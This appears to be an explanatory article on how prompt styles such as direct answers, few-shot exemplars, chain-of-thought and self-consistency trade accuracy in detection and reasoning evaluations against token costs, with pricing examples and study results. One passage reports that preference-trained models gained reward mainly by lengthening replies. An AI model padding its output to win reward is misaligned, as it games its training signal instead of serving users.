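# How prompting style trades detection accuracy against output tokens in language model evaluations

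## Detection tasks, prompt styles and tokens

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. In a detection task, an evaluator uses the prompt to ask whether an input contains a particular thing, such as a factual error in a paragraph, an unsafe request in a message, or a claim that a source does not support. The evaluator reads the reply as a yes or a no and compares it with the known answer.

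An evaluator can ask a question plainly, put solved examples before it, or tell the model to reason in writing before answering. The evaluator can also shorten the material the model reads. These choices can change how often the model is right. They also change how much text it reads and writes, and companies that sell access to models charge for both by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The pricing guide *Gemini API Pricing in 2026* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word.

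### One item under six prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find the error in this paragraph:

> Queen Victoria came to the British throne in 1837, at the age of 18. She married Prince Albert in 1840 and reigned until her death in 1901. Her reign lasted 73 years.

The last sentence is wrong because Victoria reigned for 63 years, not 73. A model could detect the error by recalling the length of her reign from training or by subtracting 1837 from 1901.

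A vanilla prompt contains the question and any needed instructions, but no solved examples and no instruction about whether to reason first. In this case, the prompt would be "Does the following paragraph contain a factual error?" followed by the paragraph. A plausible reply is "Yes. The length of the reign is wrong: Queen Victoria reigned for 63 years, from 1837 to 1901, not 73." The prompt doesn't specify a length, so another model might write one word or a full page.

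Adding "Answer only Yes or No" turns this into a direct-answer prompt. The model then replies "Yes", or "No" if it misses the error, and either reply takes a single token.

In a few-shot prompt, several solved examples come before the question. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting methods, call each of these an exemplar. With two exemplars, the prompt might look like this:

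> Does each paragraph contain a factual error?
>
> Paragraph: Louis XIV came to the French throne in 1643 and reigned until 1715. His reign lasted 72 years. Answer: No
>
> Paragraph: Elizabeth I came to the English throne in 1558 and reigned until 1603. Her reign lasted 54 years. Answer: Yes
>
> Paragraph: (the Victoria paragraph) Answer:

The model will probably reply "Yes" and stop, since both exemplars end in a one-word answer.

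A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The zero-shot version adds only the instruction "Let's think step by step" to the vanilla prompt. The model might reply, "Victoria came to the throne in 1837, and 18 is the right age. The marriage to Albert in 1840 is right. She died in 1901, and 1901 minus 1837 is 64, so the reign lasted at most 64 years. The stated length of 73 years is too high. The answer is Yes."

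The few-shot version uses worked exemplars instead. The evaluator keeps the two paragraphs about Louis and Elizabeth but changes their answers to "1715 minus 1643 is 72, so 72 years fits. No" and "1603 minus 1558 is 45, so 54 years does not fit. Yes". The model then tends to copy the pattern and writes "1901 minus 1837 is 64, so 73 years does not fit. Yes." This is much shorter than the zero-shot reasoning, but the model also checks less. It might miss a wrong wedding date because the exemplars only check the lengths of reigns.

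An evaluator can combine any of these styles with limited context, where the model sees only part of the material, such as one page of a paper. If the evaluator asks the vanilla question but supplies only "Her reign lasted 73 years", the model might reply, "No. The sentence contains no error that I can identify." The sentence is still wrong, but the model doesn't have the name and dates that would expose the error.

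The counts below apply the three-quarters rule to these invented prompts and replies, rounded to the nearest five tokens except for the one-word answers.

| Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 55 | 25 |
| Direct-answer | 60 | 1 |
| Few-shot, two exemplars | 110 | 1 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 60 | 70 |
| Few-shot CoT, two exemplars | 135 | 15 |
| Vanilla, limited context | 15 | 15 |

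With longer replies, a program has to find the "Yes" or "No" in the text, a step called answer extraction. The rules for this can be crude. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, took the first piece of text that fitted the expected format, so "probably 375 and 376" became 375. An evaluator can also use self-consistency, which means running a CoT prompt several times, with some randomness in the wording of the replies, and taking the most common answer. Five runs of the zero-shot CoT prompt above would produce about 350 output tokens.

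### Where the styles came from

Few-shot prompting became standard with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model as many exemplars as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training). Until then, researchers usually adapted a model to a task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples.

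In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written reasoning to the exemplars, which at the time helped only very large models. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the exemplars with the phrase "Let's think step by step". They called this zero-shot CoT and the earlier method few-shot CoT.

"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt has no exemplars, so it covers vanilla, direct-answer and zero-shot CoT prompts. Kojima and colleagues' plain "zero-shot" baseline ended in a phrase such as "The answer is", which makes it a direct-answer prompt. Wei and colleagues' "standard prompting" is a few-shot prompt whose exemplars give only the answer.

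In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write reasoning before it answers, without being asked. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison noted that users now also pay for "reasoning tokens", which are billed as output but hidden from them. A direct-answer prompt shortens such a model's visible reply, but the model may still produce a long chain of hidden reasoning.

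### How written reasoning becomes input to the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far, including its own output, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

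This is why the order of reasoning and answer matters. Given a direct-answer prompt x, a model without hidden reasoning picks its answer a from P(a | x), the probability of each answer given the prompt alone. Given a CoT prompt, it writes its reasoning r first and then picks from P(a | x, r), the probability of each answer given both the prompt and the reasoning. In the Victoria example, once the model has written "1901 minus 1837 is 64", the number 64 is part of the input to every later step, so the model can compare 64 with 73 without doing the subtraction in the same step. Mistakes also carry forward. If the model had written 74, the stated 73 years would have looked about right, and "No" would have become the more likely answer.

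Kojima and colleagues made this process explicit by running the model twice. The first run produced the reasoning. For the second, they added the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to the end of the original prompt, and the model completed the phrase with its answer.

By contrast, the vanilla reply above answers "Yes" and then explains, so the visible explanation came too late to influence the answer. A reply can therefore contain reasoning, and use as many tokens as a CoT reply, without the reasoning improving its answer.

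### Why output costs more than input

Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, exemplars and the material to check. Output tokens are everything it generates, including hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the company bills hidden reasoning tokens as output although it does not show them, and a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Google's price list likewise includes "thinking tokens" in the output price. A one-word reply of "Yes" can therefore be billed as 501 output tokens if the model first writes 500 hidden ones. The number of hidden tokens also depends on the model's effort setting.

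Hidden tokens count toward any limit the evaluator sets on output. If the limit is low, the model can use it up before it writes a visible word, and the evaluator pays for a blank reply. In a detection test, a scoring program that doesn't check for blank replies might count one as a "No". OpenAI recommends that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a ratio of five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the same ratio, at $10 and $50. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists October 2026 prices from several providers, with ratios between three and five. The ratio has varied over time. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page, it is one for the old model davinci-002 and eight for GPT-5.

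At Anthropic's rates, and excluding hidden reasoning, a thousand items like the Victoria paragraph would cost about $0.52 with the direct-answer prompt and $3.28 with zero-shot CoT. The two prompts are the same length, so the difference comes entirely from the replies. The few-shot prompt would cost $0.92, nearly all of it for input. This can be reduced because the exemplars are the same for every item, and providers can store the processed start of a prompt and charge less to reuse it. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused input, and Anthropic charges a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2.

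The price gap between input and output tokens reflects how the hardware processes them. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, it generates output tokens one at a time. Each step has to load the model's weights from memory to produce one token, so the chip spends most of its time moving data. Providers reduce this overhead by serving many users at once, so that they share each load of the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to one warehouse trip that fills many orders. But at every step the model must still reread a separate stored record of each user's text, which grows with the text.

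Length costs time for the same reason. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, timed five small models that handle both images and text on a laptop graphics chip. They found that a simple formula fits the total time well:

time ≈ (time per input token × input tokens) + (time per output token × output tokens) + fixed overhead

Generating an output token took between 11 and 39 times as long as processing an input token. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, took 8.18 milliseconds per output token and 0.67 milliseconds per input token. At those speeds, the two exemplars in the few-shot prompt would add about 0.03 seconds to a direct answer, and the reasoning in the zero-shot CoT reply would add more than half a second. Large models on shared servers will run at different speeds, but they also generate text in sequence.

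Dollar costs are harder to compare when evaluators run a model on their own hardware, because an idle chip costs as much per hour as a busy one. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the cost of running one model on the same chips at different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. Token counts do not depend on load, so they are the steadier measure for comparing prompts.

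### Counting hits and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. It is the most familiar score, but on its own it can mislead, particularly when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a model checks 1,000 paragraphs, and 100 of them contain an error:

| | Model answers Yes | Model answers No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph has an error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Paragraph has no error | 90 | 810 | 900 |

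The model is right 80 + 810 = 890 times, so its accuracy is 89 percent. A program that always answered "No" would be 90 percent accurate without detecting any of the positive cases.

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 170, or 47 percent. More than half of the flags are false alarms despite the low FPR, because harmless cases are nine times as common as real ones.

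Precision therefore depends on the share of test paragraphs that contain errors. If half of the 1,000 paragraphs had errors, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 89 percent, and accuracy would fall to 85 percent.

The distinction matters because rewording a prompt can make a model flag more paragraphs without making it better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. If a new prompt led the model in the table to catch ten more errors and flag ten more sound paragraphs, recall would rise to 90 percent and the FPR to about 11 percent, but accuracy would stay at 89 percent.

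## How accuracy and token cost are weighed against each other

An evaluator who wants to compare two prompts needs the cost of each as well as its accuracy. When a provider charges by the token, the cost of one item is:

cost per item = number of samples × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The number of samples is one unless the evaluator uses self-consistency. OpenAI's version of the formula has a third term for cached input, which has a lower price.

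When the prompt is short and the reply is long, output makes up almost all of the cost. Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* lists the cost of drawings that several models produced as code. At GPT-6 Astra's highest effort setting, one drawing took 16 input tokens and 12,638 output tokens and cost 63.21 cents, of which the input accounted for less than 0.02 cents.

Researchers differ on which tokens to count. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts only the tokens a model generates, but includes every call, so critiques and discarded drafts add to the total. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) counts only the tokens each method adds to the prompt, and caps replies at under 200 tokens. Zero-shot CoT adds 164 tokens, while two methods that insert solved examples add 1,741 and 1,816, and the paper concludes that zero-shot CoT is the most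 cost-effective. But this count leaves out the reasoning tokens the model generates. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, 200 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 1,000 tokens of prompt.

### How token use grows

Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025) count input and output tokens together in *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*. They use "big O" notation from computer science, which describes how fast a quantity grows as its variables get large and ignores fixed amounts. Their unit is the text of one question plus the shortest possible answer. In the table, k is the number of exemplars, p is the number of samples, α is the extra text that reasoning adds, and ψ is any other text the model writes in reply to a vanilla prompt.

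| Prompt | Tokens, in units | Growth class |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 + ψ | Constant |
| Zero-shot CoT | 1 + α | Constant |
| Few-shot | 1 + k | Linear in k |
| Few-shot CoT | (1 + α) × (1 + k) | Linear in k |
| Self-consistency with few-shot CoT | p × (1 + α) × (1 + k) | k times p |

In few-shot CoT, every exemplar includes its own reasoning, so α appears once for each exemplar and once for the reply. Self-consistency multiplies the total token count by p because each sample requires sending the whole prompt again.

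In the experiments, the order of the three classes held for every model and benchmark, but the predicted token ratios were often far from the measured ones. With an average of five exemplars, few-shot CoT should use five times as many tokens as a vanilla prompt, but the measured ratio was 3.0. For self-consistency with ten samples, the predicted ratio was 50 and the measured ratio was 29.3. One reason is that the models explained their answers even when not prompted to, which made the vanilla replies longer than assumed in the theory.

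Settings in the same class can also differ greatly in token use. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen-4B, a small reasoning model, used an average of 1,943 tokens with reasoning switched off and 8,728 with it on, although both settings are classed as constant.

### Average and marginal token cost

To bring in accuracy, Sypherd and colleagues use two measures:

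average token cost = tokens ÷ accuracy

marginal token cost = (tokens₂ − tokens₁) ÷ (accuracy₂ − accuracy₁)

Accuracy is measured in percentage points, and prompt 2 uses more tokens than prompt 1. The average tokens per point is all of a prompt's tokens divided by all its points, including points that a prompt using fewer tokens would also get. The marginal tokens per point is only the extra tokens prompt 2 uses divided by the extra points it gains.

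The tests used three models that anyone can download (open-weight models), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, where "B" stands for billions of weights. The questions came from BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). All three benchmarks test general question answering rather than detection, and none of the models is a reasoning model.

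These are the results for Llama on BIG-Bench Hard. Each marginal cost compares a prompt with the one in the row above.

| Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total | Accuracy | Average cost | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 172 | 221 | 393 | 51.1% | 7.7 | |
| Zero-shot CoT | 178 | 351 | 530 | 63.2% | 8.4 | 11 |
| Few-shot CoT, 3 exemplars | 876 | 335 | 1,212 | 70.5% | 17.2 | 93 |
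| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 8,758 | 2,177 | 10,935 | 73.1% | 149.6 | 3,740 |

Moving from the vanilla prompt to zero-shot CoT adds 137 tokens per question and 12.1 points of accuracy, or about 11 tokens per point. The exemplars add another 682 tokens for 7.3 points, and self-consistency's ten samples add 9,723 tokens for 2.6 points. Since one percentage point is one more correct answer per hundred questions, each extra correct answer takes about 1,100 extra tokens with zero-shot CoT and about 374,000 with self-consistency.

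The number of extra tokens per point of accuracy gained is unreliable when the gain is small. Each accuracy in the table has a standard error of about half a point. If the errors are independent, the true gain from self-consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.0 points, which would mean anywhere from about 8,100 to 2,400 extra tokens per point. The figure also depends on which sample counts are compared. With five samples, Llama scored 72.7 percent using 5,468 tokens, so going from one sample to five took about 1,900 tokens per point, and going from five to ten took about 13,700. The second figure is based on a gain of 0.4 points, which is well within the error.

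Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, Sypherd and colleagues report a mean of 65.3 extra tokens per point of accuracy gained in moving from vanilla prompting to few-shot CoT, and 6,701.8 in moving from few-shot CoT to self-consistency with ten samples. Cases where accuracy barely changed raise the second mean considerably. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen 32B gained 0.4 points for about 6,900 extra tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per point. Dividing the total extra tokens by the total points gained gives about 3,900 tokens per point, so returns still fall steeply, but by less than the mean suggests.

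*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found a similar pattern in more recent models. Token use rose almost in proportion to the number of samples, while accuracy soon leveled off. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Google's Flash-Lite model improved up to about 10 samples and got slightly worse beyond 15.

A method can use few extra tokens per point of accuracy gained and still produce a smaller total gain than a less efficient one. Switching on Qwen-4B's reasoning raised its accuracy from 53.0 to 77.1 percent, using about 281 extra tokens per point. This gain was twice as large as Llama's from zero-shot CoT but took about 25 times as many tokens per point, though the two models were measured on different tests.

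A marginal cost can also be negative. With three exemplars that included answers but no reasoning, Llama used 646 tokens and scored only 35.4 percent. It used 253 more tokens than with the vanilla prompt and scored 15.7 points lower, for a marginal cost of −16. Sorting prompts from lowest marginal cost to highest would put this one first. If two prompts have equal accuracy, the measure is undefined, and the evaluator can choose the one that uses fewer tokens.

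The token counts are approximate. Sypherd and colleagues divided the number of characters by four, a rule of thumb for English that doesn't carry over to every language. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test with the same questions in 43 languages, found that a Claude model cost 2.22 times as much to run in Thai as in English. Sypherd and colleagues also dropped empty and extremely long replies from the token counts, which removed between 2.5 and 5 percent of Llama's replies for the prompts in the table. In some of the dropped replies the model had got stuck repeating itself, and an evaluator who pays by the token would still pay for those.

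### Why total tokens can mislead

Adding input and output tokens together treats them as equally expensive. On MMLU, Qwen 32B used 169 input tokens and 357 output tokens with zero-shot CoT, and scored 84.5 percent. With four worked exemplars, it used 966 input tokens and 186 output tokens, and scored 85.2 percent. Few-shot CoT used more than twice as many tokens in total, but the exemplars shortened the replies by almost half, so which prompt is cheaper depends on the price of output tokens relative to input tokens.

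Let r be the output price divided by the input price. In multiples of the input price, the costs are:

zero-shot CoT = 169 + 357r

few-shot CoT = 966 + 186r

The two are equal when 171r = 797, so r is about 4.7. Above that ratio, few-shot CoT is cheaper.

Current ratios of output price to input price fall on both sides of the threshold. Output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens in *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The ratio is five for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and a little over eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on Google's list. The table applies these prices to Qwen's token counts. It compares only the price lists, because the other models would write replies of different lengths.

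| Prices | Output ÷ input | Zero-shot CoT, 1,000 questions | Few-shot CoT, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 3.0 | $0.82 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.0 | $19.54 | $18.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 8.3 | $0.94 | $0.75 |

Caching the exemplars further reduces the relative cost of few-shot prompts. At DeepSeek, cached input costs a thirtieth of the normal price. If all four exemplars came from the cache, few-shot CoT would cost about $0.50 per thousand questions and be the cheaper option there too.

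Lengthening a prompt can make it cheaper under OpenAI's caching rules. For its newer models, OpenAI caches a shared opening only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, and the four exemplars come to about 800. Storing the opening on the first request costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and on most of these models reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price. OpenAI calculates that an evaluator with ten requests saves money by extending any shared opening of 221 tokens or more to the 1,024-token minimum. In the Qwen example, adding about 230 tokens of instructions or examples would cut the cost at GPT-6 Astra's prices from $18.96 to about $12, assuming that every later request finds the stored text and that the additions don't change the replies.

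OpenAI illustrates prompt caching with a detection task, in which a model decides whether a chat shows that the user was satisfied. The prompt begins with the grading rules and labeled examples, which run just over the minimum length for caching, and ends with the chat. In one deployment that followed this approach, about 70 percent of input tokens came from the cache.

Prices also change the comparison between zero-shot CoT and exemplars for Llama on BIG-Bench Hard. Each point gained by adding exemplars took eight times as many total tokens as each point gained from zero-shot CoT. At GPT-6 Astra's prices and without caching, however, zero-shot CoT would cost about 5 cents per extra correct answer over the vanilla prompt, and the exemplars about 8 cents per further correct answer. The exemplars add 698 input tokens but shorten the replies by 16 tokens. Self-consistency would still be expensive,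 at about $6.60 per extra correct answer.

### The Economical Prompting Index

McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?*, combine accuracy and token use in a single score, the Economical Prompting Index (EPI):

EPI = A × e^(−C × T)

A is accuracy from 0 to 1, T is the total number of tokens per question, and C is a number the user picks to set how much cost matters. When C is zero, the index equals accuracy. McDonald and colleagues suggest 0.00025 for slight concern about cost, 0.0005 for moderate concern and 0.002 for major concern. At the moderate level, every 1,000 tokens multiply the index by about 0.61.

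They tested six prompting methods on ten models and four benchmarks, with about 200 questions from each. On GSM8K, the average model scored 86 percent with a plain prompt (218 tokens), 89 percent with zero-shot CoT (257 tokens) and 95 percent with self-consistency over three samples (773 tokens). Putting those averages into the formula gives:

| Prompt | C = 0 | C = 0.00025 | C = 0.0005 | C = 0.002 |
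|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Self-consistency, 3 samples | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Each of the three prompts ranks first at some value of C, so the ranking depends on the choice of C. Two prompts tie when C equals ln(A₁ ÷ A₂) ÷ (T₁ − T₂), where A is a prompt's accuracy and T is its token count. McDonald and colleagues apply this formula to a hypothetical company that answers a million customer questions a day at $45 per million tokens. Zero-shot CoT gives 89 percent accuracy for 257 tokens, and a plain prompt gives 86 percent for 137, so the plain prompt ranks higher when C exceeds 0.00029.

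It is hard to know whether a real company's C is above or below 0.00029. The same question is easier to answer in money. Zero-shot CoT uses 120 more tokens per question, which comes to $5,400 a day, and gets 30,000 more questions right. That is 18 cents per extra correct answer, so the reasoning is worth buying if a wrong answer costs the company more than that. (The plain prompt would save nearly $2 million a year at these rates. McDonald and colleagues put the saving at $134,700, which doesn't follow from their own figures.)

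The index has the same weakness as total tokens, since it gives input and output equal weight. Its suggested values of C suit replies of a few hundred tokens, but not the output of reasoning models. Even at the "slight" level, reasoning lowers Qwen-4B's score from 0.33 to 0.09, although it raises accuracy by 24 points.

### Why ratios fail

Sypherd and colleagues point out a flaw in average token cost, their own measure of tokens used per percentage point of accuracy. On a test with four answer options, the prompt "Output (B)" scores about 25 percent if the right answers are evenly spread. It doesn't need to include the question, so it uses about four tokens in all, or 0.16 per point. The lowest figure in any of their real experiments was 3.47, so by this measure "Output (B)" is more than 20 times as efficient as the best real prompt.

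Inverting the ratio still allows short, inaccurate answers to outscore longer, more accurate ones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 399 correct answers per 100,000 output tokens for GPT-4o with rudely worded prompts. Always answering "B" in one token, with 25 percent accuracy, would score 25,000. The EPI has the same problem when C is high. At the "major" level, always answering "B" scores 0.25, while self-consistency on MMLU scores 0.14 despite its 84 percent accuracy.

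Under all these measures, a large enough saving in tokens can make up for poor accuracy, but in practice an evaluator can't combine many blind guesses into one good answer. The problem is worse in detection tasks where real cases are rare, because always answering "No" is then highly accurate and uses few tokens.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

An evaluator can plot accuracy against output tokens and discard only the options that are clearly worse, without merging the two numbers. One option dominates another if it is at least as accurate, uses no more tokens, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The options that no other option dominates form the accuracy-cost frontier.

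For Llama on BIG-Bench Hard, the vanilla prompt dominates the few-shot prompt without reasoning, which used more tokens and scored lower. The four prompts in the earlier table all stay on the frontier. A prompt that always gave the same answer would also stay on the frontier, because no other prompt would use as few tokens. Including it does little harm here, since the plot shows its low accuracy and any minimum accuracy requirement would exclude it.

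The frontier still depends on how the evaluator measures cost. If only output tokens count, few-shot CoT dominates zero-shot CoT for Llama because it is more accurate and uses 335 tokens rather than 351. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) found a similar shift when comparing nine models on a chemistry task. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were on the frontier whether cost was measured in dollars or tokens. The third model on the frontier was GPT-6 Luna when cost was measured in dollars (25 percent accuracy at 1.5 cents per molecule) and Claude Opus 5.5 when it was measured in tokens (54 percent accuracy at 73,200 tokens). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, now reports dollars, time and output tokens per task separately.

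Small errors in measured accuracy can also put an option on the frontier by chance. On MMLU, Llama scored 69.4 percent with zero-shot CoT, using 550 tokens, and 69.5 percent with ten-sample self-consistency, using 12,006. Both are on the frontier, although the 0.1-point gap between them is much smaller than the standard error, which is more than one point.

A frontier narrows the options, but to choose among them an evaluator needs a budget, a minimum accuracy or a price for mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a task close to detection, in which a model decides which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The cheapest model on its chart labels a million words for $8.80 with 85.6 percent accuracy. Gemma 4 31B reaches 92.4 percent for $35.40, and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting reaches 95.6 percent for $10,700. Moving from the cheapest model to Gemma costs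 about 0.04 cents for each extra correct label, and moving from Gemma to GPT-5.5 costs about 33 cents.

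## Vanilla prompts and what models do by default

A vanilla prompt does not specify the form of the reply. Given the Victoria paragraph and the plain question, one model might answer "Yes" immediately, while another might first subtract 1837 from 1901. An evaluator would record both as vanilla results, but the second reply already contains a chain of thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt would probably change that reply very little.

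The measured gain from CoT therefore depends on the baseline. For one model on one set of questions, the accuracies fit together like this:

CoT − direct = (CoT − vanilla) + (vanilla − direct)

Suppose a model scores 50 percent with a direct-answer prompt, 62 percent with a vanilla prompt and 65 percent with CoT, and its replies average 5, 150 and 200 tokens respectively. An evaluator who uses the direct-answer prompt as the baseline would report that CoT gains 15 points for 195 extra tokens. An evaluator who uses the vanilla prompt would report a gain of 3 points for 50 extra tokens from the same CoT runs.

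Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B measured different gains from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, using different baselines. Sypherd and colleagues found that zero-shot CoT added 12.1 points over a vanilla prompt on BIG-Bench Hard. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared CoT with direct answers and found that CoT raised the average over 25 tasks by 23 points, from 46 to 69 percent. The tasks also differ, so the baseline may explain only part of the gap between these gains.

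A low direct-answer score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information it needs. Mehrafarin and Konstas adjusted Llama's internal state once, just before it began to reply to the direct prompt, and accuracy rose to 85 percent with a tenth of CoT's tokens. But they built a separate adjustment for each question by checking which internal states from the CoT run led to the correct answer, so an evaluator would need to know the answers already to use this method.

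### Why models explain themselves unasked

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developers train the language model to earn high scores from it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied this process in three settings and found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer replies. Replacing the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length still reproduced most of the benefit of preference training. The paper traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned a bias toward length from the preference data.

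This explains why replies are long, but not why they contain useful reasoning, since an explanation that follows the answer adds tokens without improving the answer. Developers have also trained models directly on step-by-step solutions, and *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) reports that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already used CoT by default on reasoning problems.

As a result, switching from a vanilla prompt to zero-shot CoT can add relatively few tokens. In tests by Sypherd and colleagues, where the vanilla prompt was just the benchmark question, zero-shot CoT used on average only 1.3 times as many tokens, counting input and output together.

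### The Wharton study

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of prompt in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. The Wharton School study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This benchmark tests general question answering, not detection. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

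The direct prompt instructed the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking". The CoT prompt included "Think step by step." The default prompt included neither instruction and also omitted the line on how to format the answer. Most models responded to the default prompt with brief reasoning before the answer.

The table compares CoT with the direct prompt. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials.

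| Model | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions always right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5% | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | No significant change |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4%, not significant | Fell |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1% | No notable change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9% | No notable change |
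| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3% | −13.1% |

Most of CoT's advantage disappeared when it was compared with the default prompt. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models reason without being asked, and that asking these models to reason made little difference. Much of the gain in the table therefore exists because the direct condition forbade reasoning. The comparison with the default prompt is imperfect because that prompt also lacked the format line, which could have affected the answers.

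The three reasoning models gained little for a related reason: even their "direct" replies may have followed hidden reasoning.

Average accuracy could also rise while consistency fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain, but the number of questions it answered correctly every time fell. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to occasional errors on easy questions that the model would otherwise get right.

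A small error rate is enough to cause it. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row is p²⁵. Consider one easy and one hard question:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average accuracy | Chance that the easy question is right 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| CoT | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 28% |

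In this invented case, CoT raises the average by 17.5 points, but the model will probably make at least one mistake on a question it used to answer perfectly. CoT is better for an evaluator who runs each item once and wants the highest score. Someone who needs a detector to give the same verdict on the same message every time might prefer the direct prompt.

CoT also took longer than the direct prompt. It added 5 to 15 seconds per request (35 to 600 percent) for the non-reasoning models and 10 to 20 seconds (20 to 80 percent) for the reasoning models, even though the reasoning models gained much less accuracy.

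### Token counts on a chemistry benchmark

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts for newer models. The benchmark has 200 four-option questions whose answers come from simulations in PHREEQC, an open-source program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. The main purpose was to test models that can run the program, but the models also answered without it, once with a direct prompt and once with CoT.

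The two prompts were almost the same length, at roughly 170 to 190 tokens per question, so nearly all the difference in token use came from the output. The token counts below are totals for all 200 questions. The last column gives the change in percentage points and a 95 percent interval, calculated as if the two runs were independent.

| Model | Output, direct | Output, CoT | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, CoT | Change |
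|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,600 | 225,396 | 37.0% | 43.0% | +6 (−4 to +16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,200 | 55,627 | 27.0% | 35.0% | +8 (−1 to +17) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,200 | 77,627 | 27.5% | 34.5% | +7 (−2 to +16) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,018 | 58,569 | 39.0% | 35.0% | −4 (−14 to +6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 105,549 | 209,771 | 42.0% | 38.0% | −4 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,230,869 | 5,603,377 | 36.5% | 27.5% | −9 (−18 to 0) |
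| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3,964,492 | 5,180,764 | 38.5% | 40.5% | +2 (−8 to +12) |

Output length varied widely between models under direct prompting. GPT-5.4 produced 6 tokens per question and Sonnet 8, enough for little more than an answer letter. Opus produced 528. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used almost 20,000, because Google's interface counts hidden thinking as output. CoT multiplied Sonnet's output by 141 but Gemini 3 Flash Preview's by only 1.3. Gemini's ratio is small because its direct run was already very long, so CoT on Gemini still uses many tokens.

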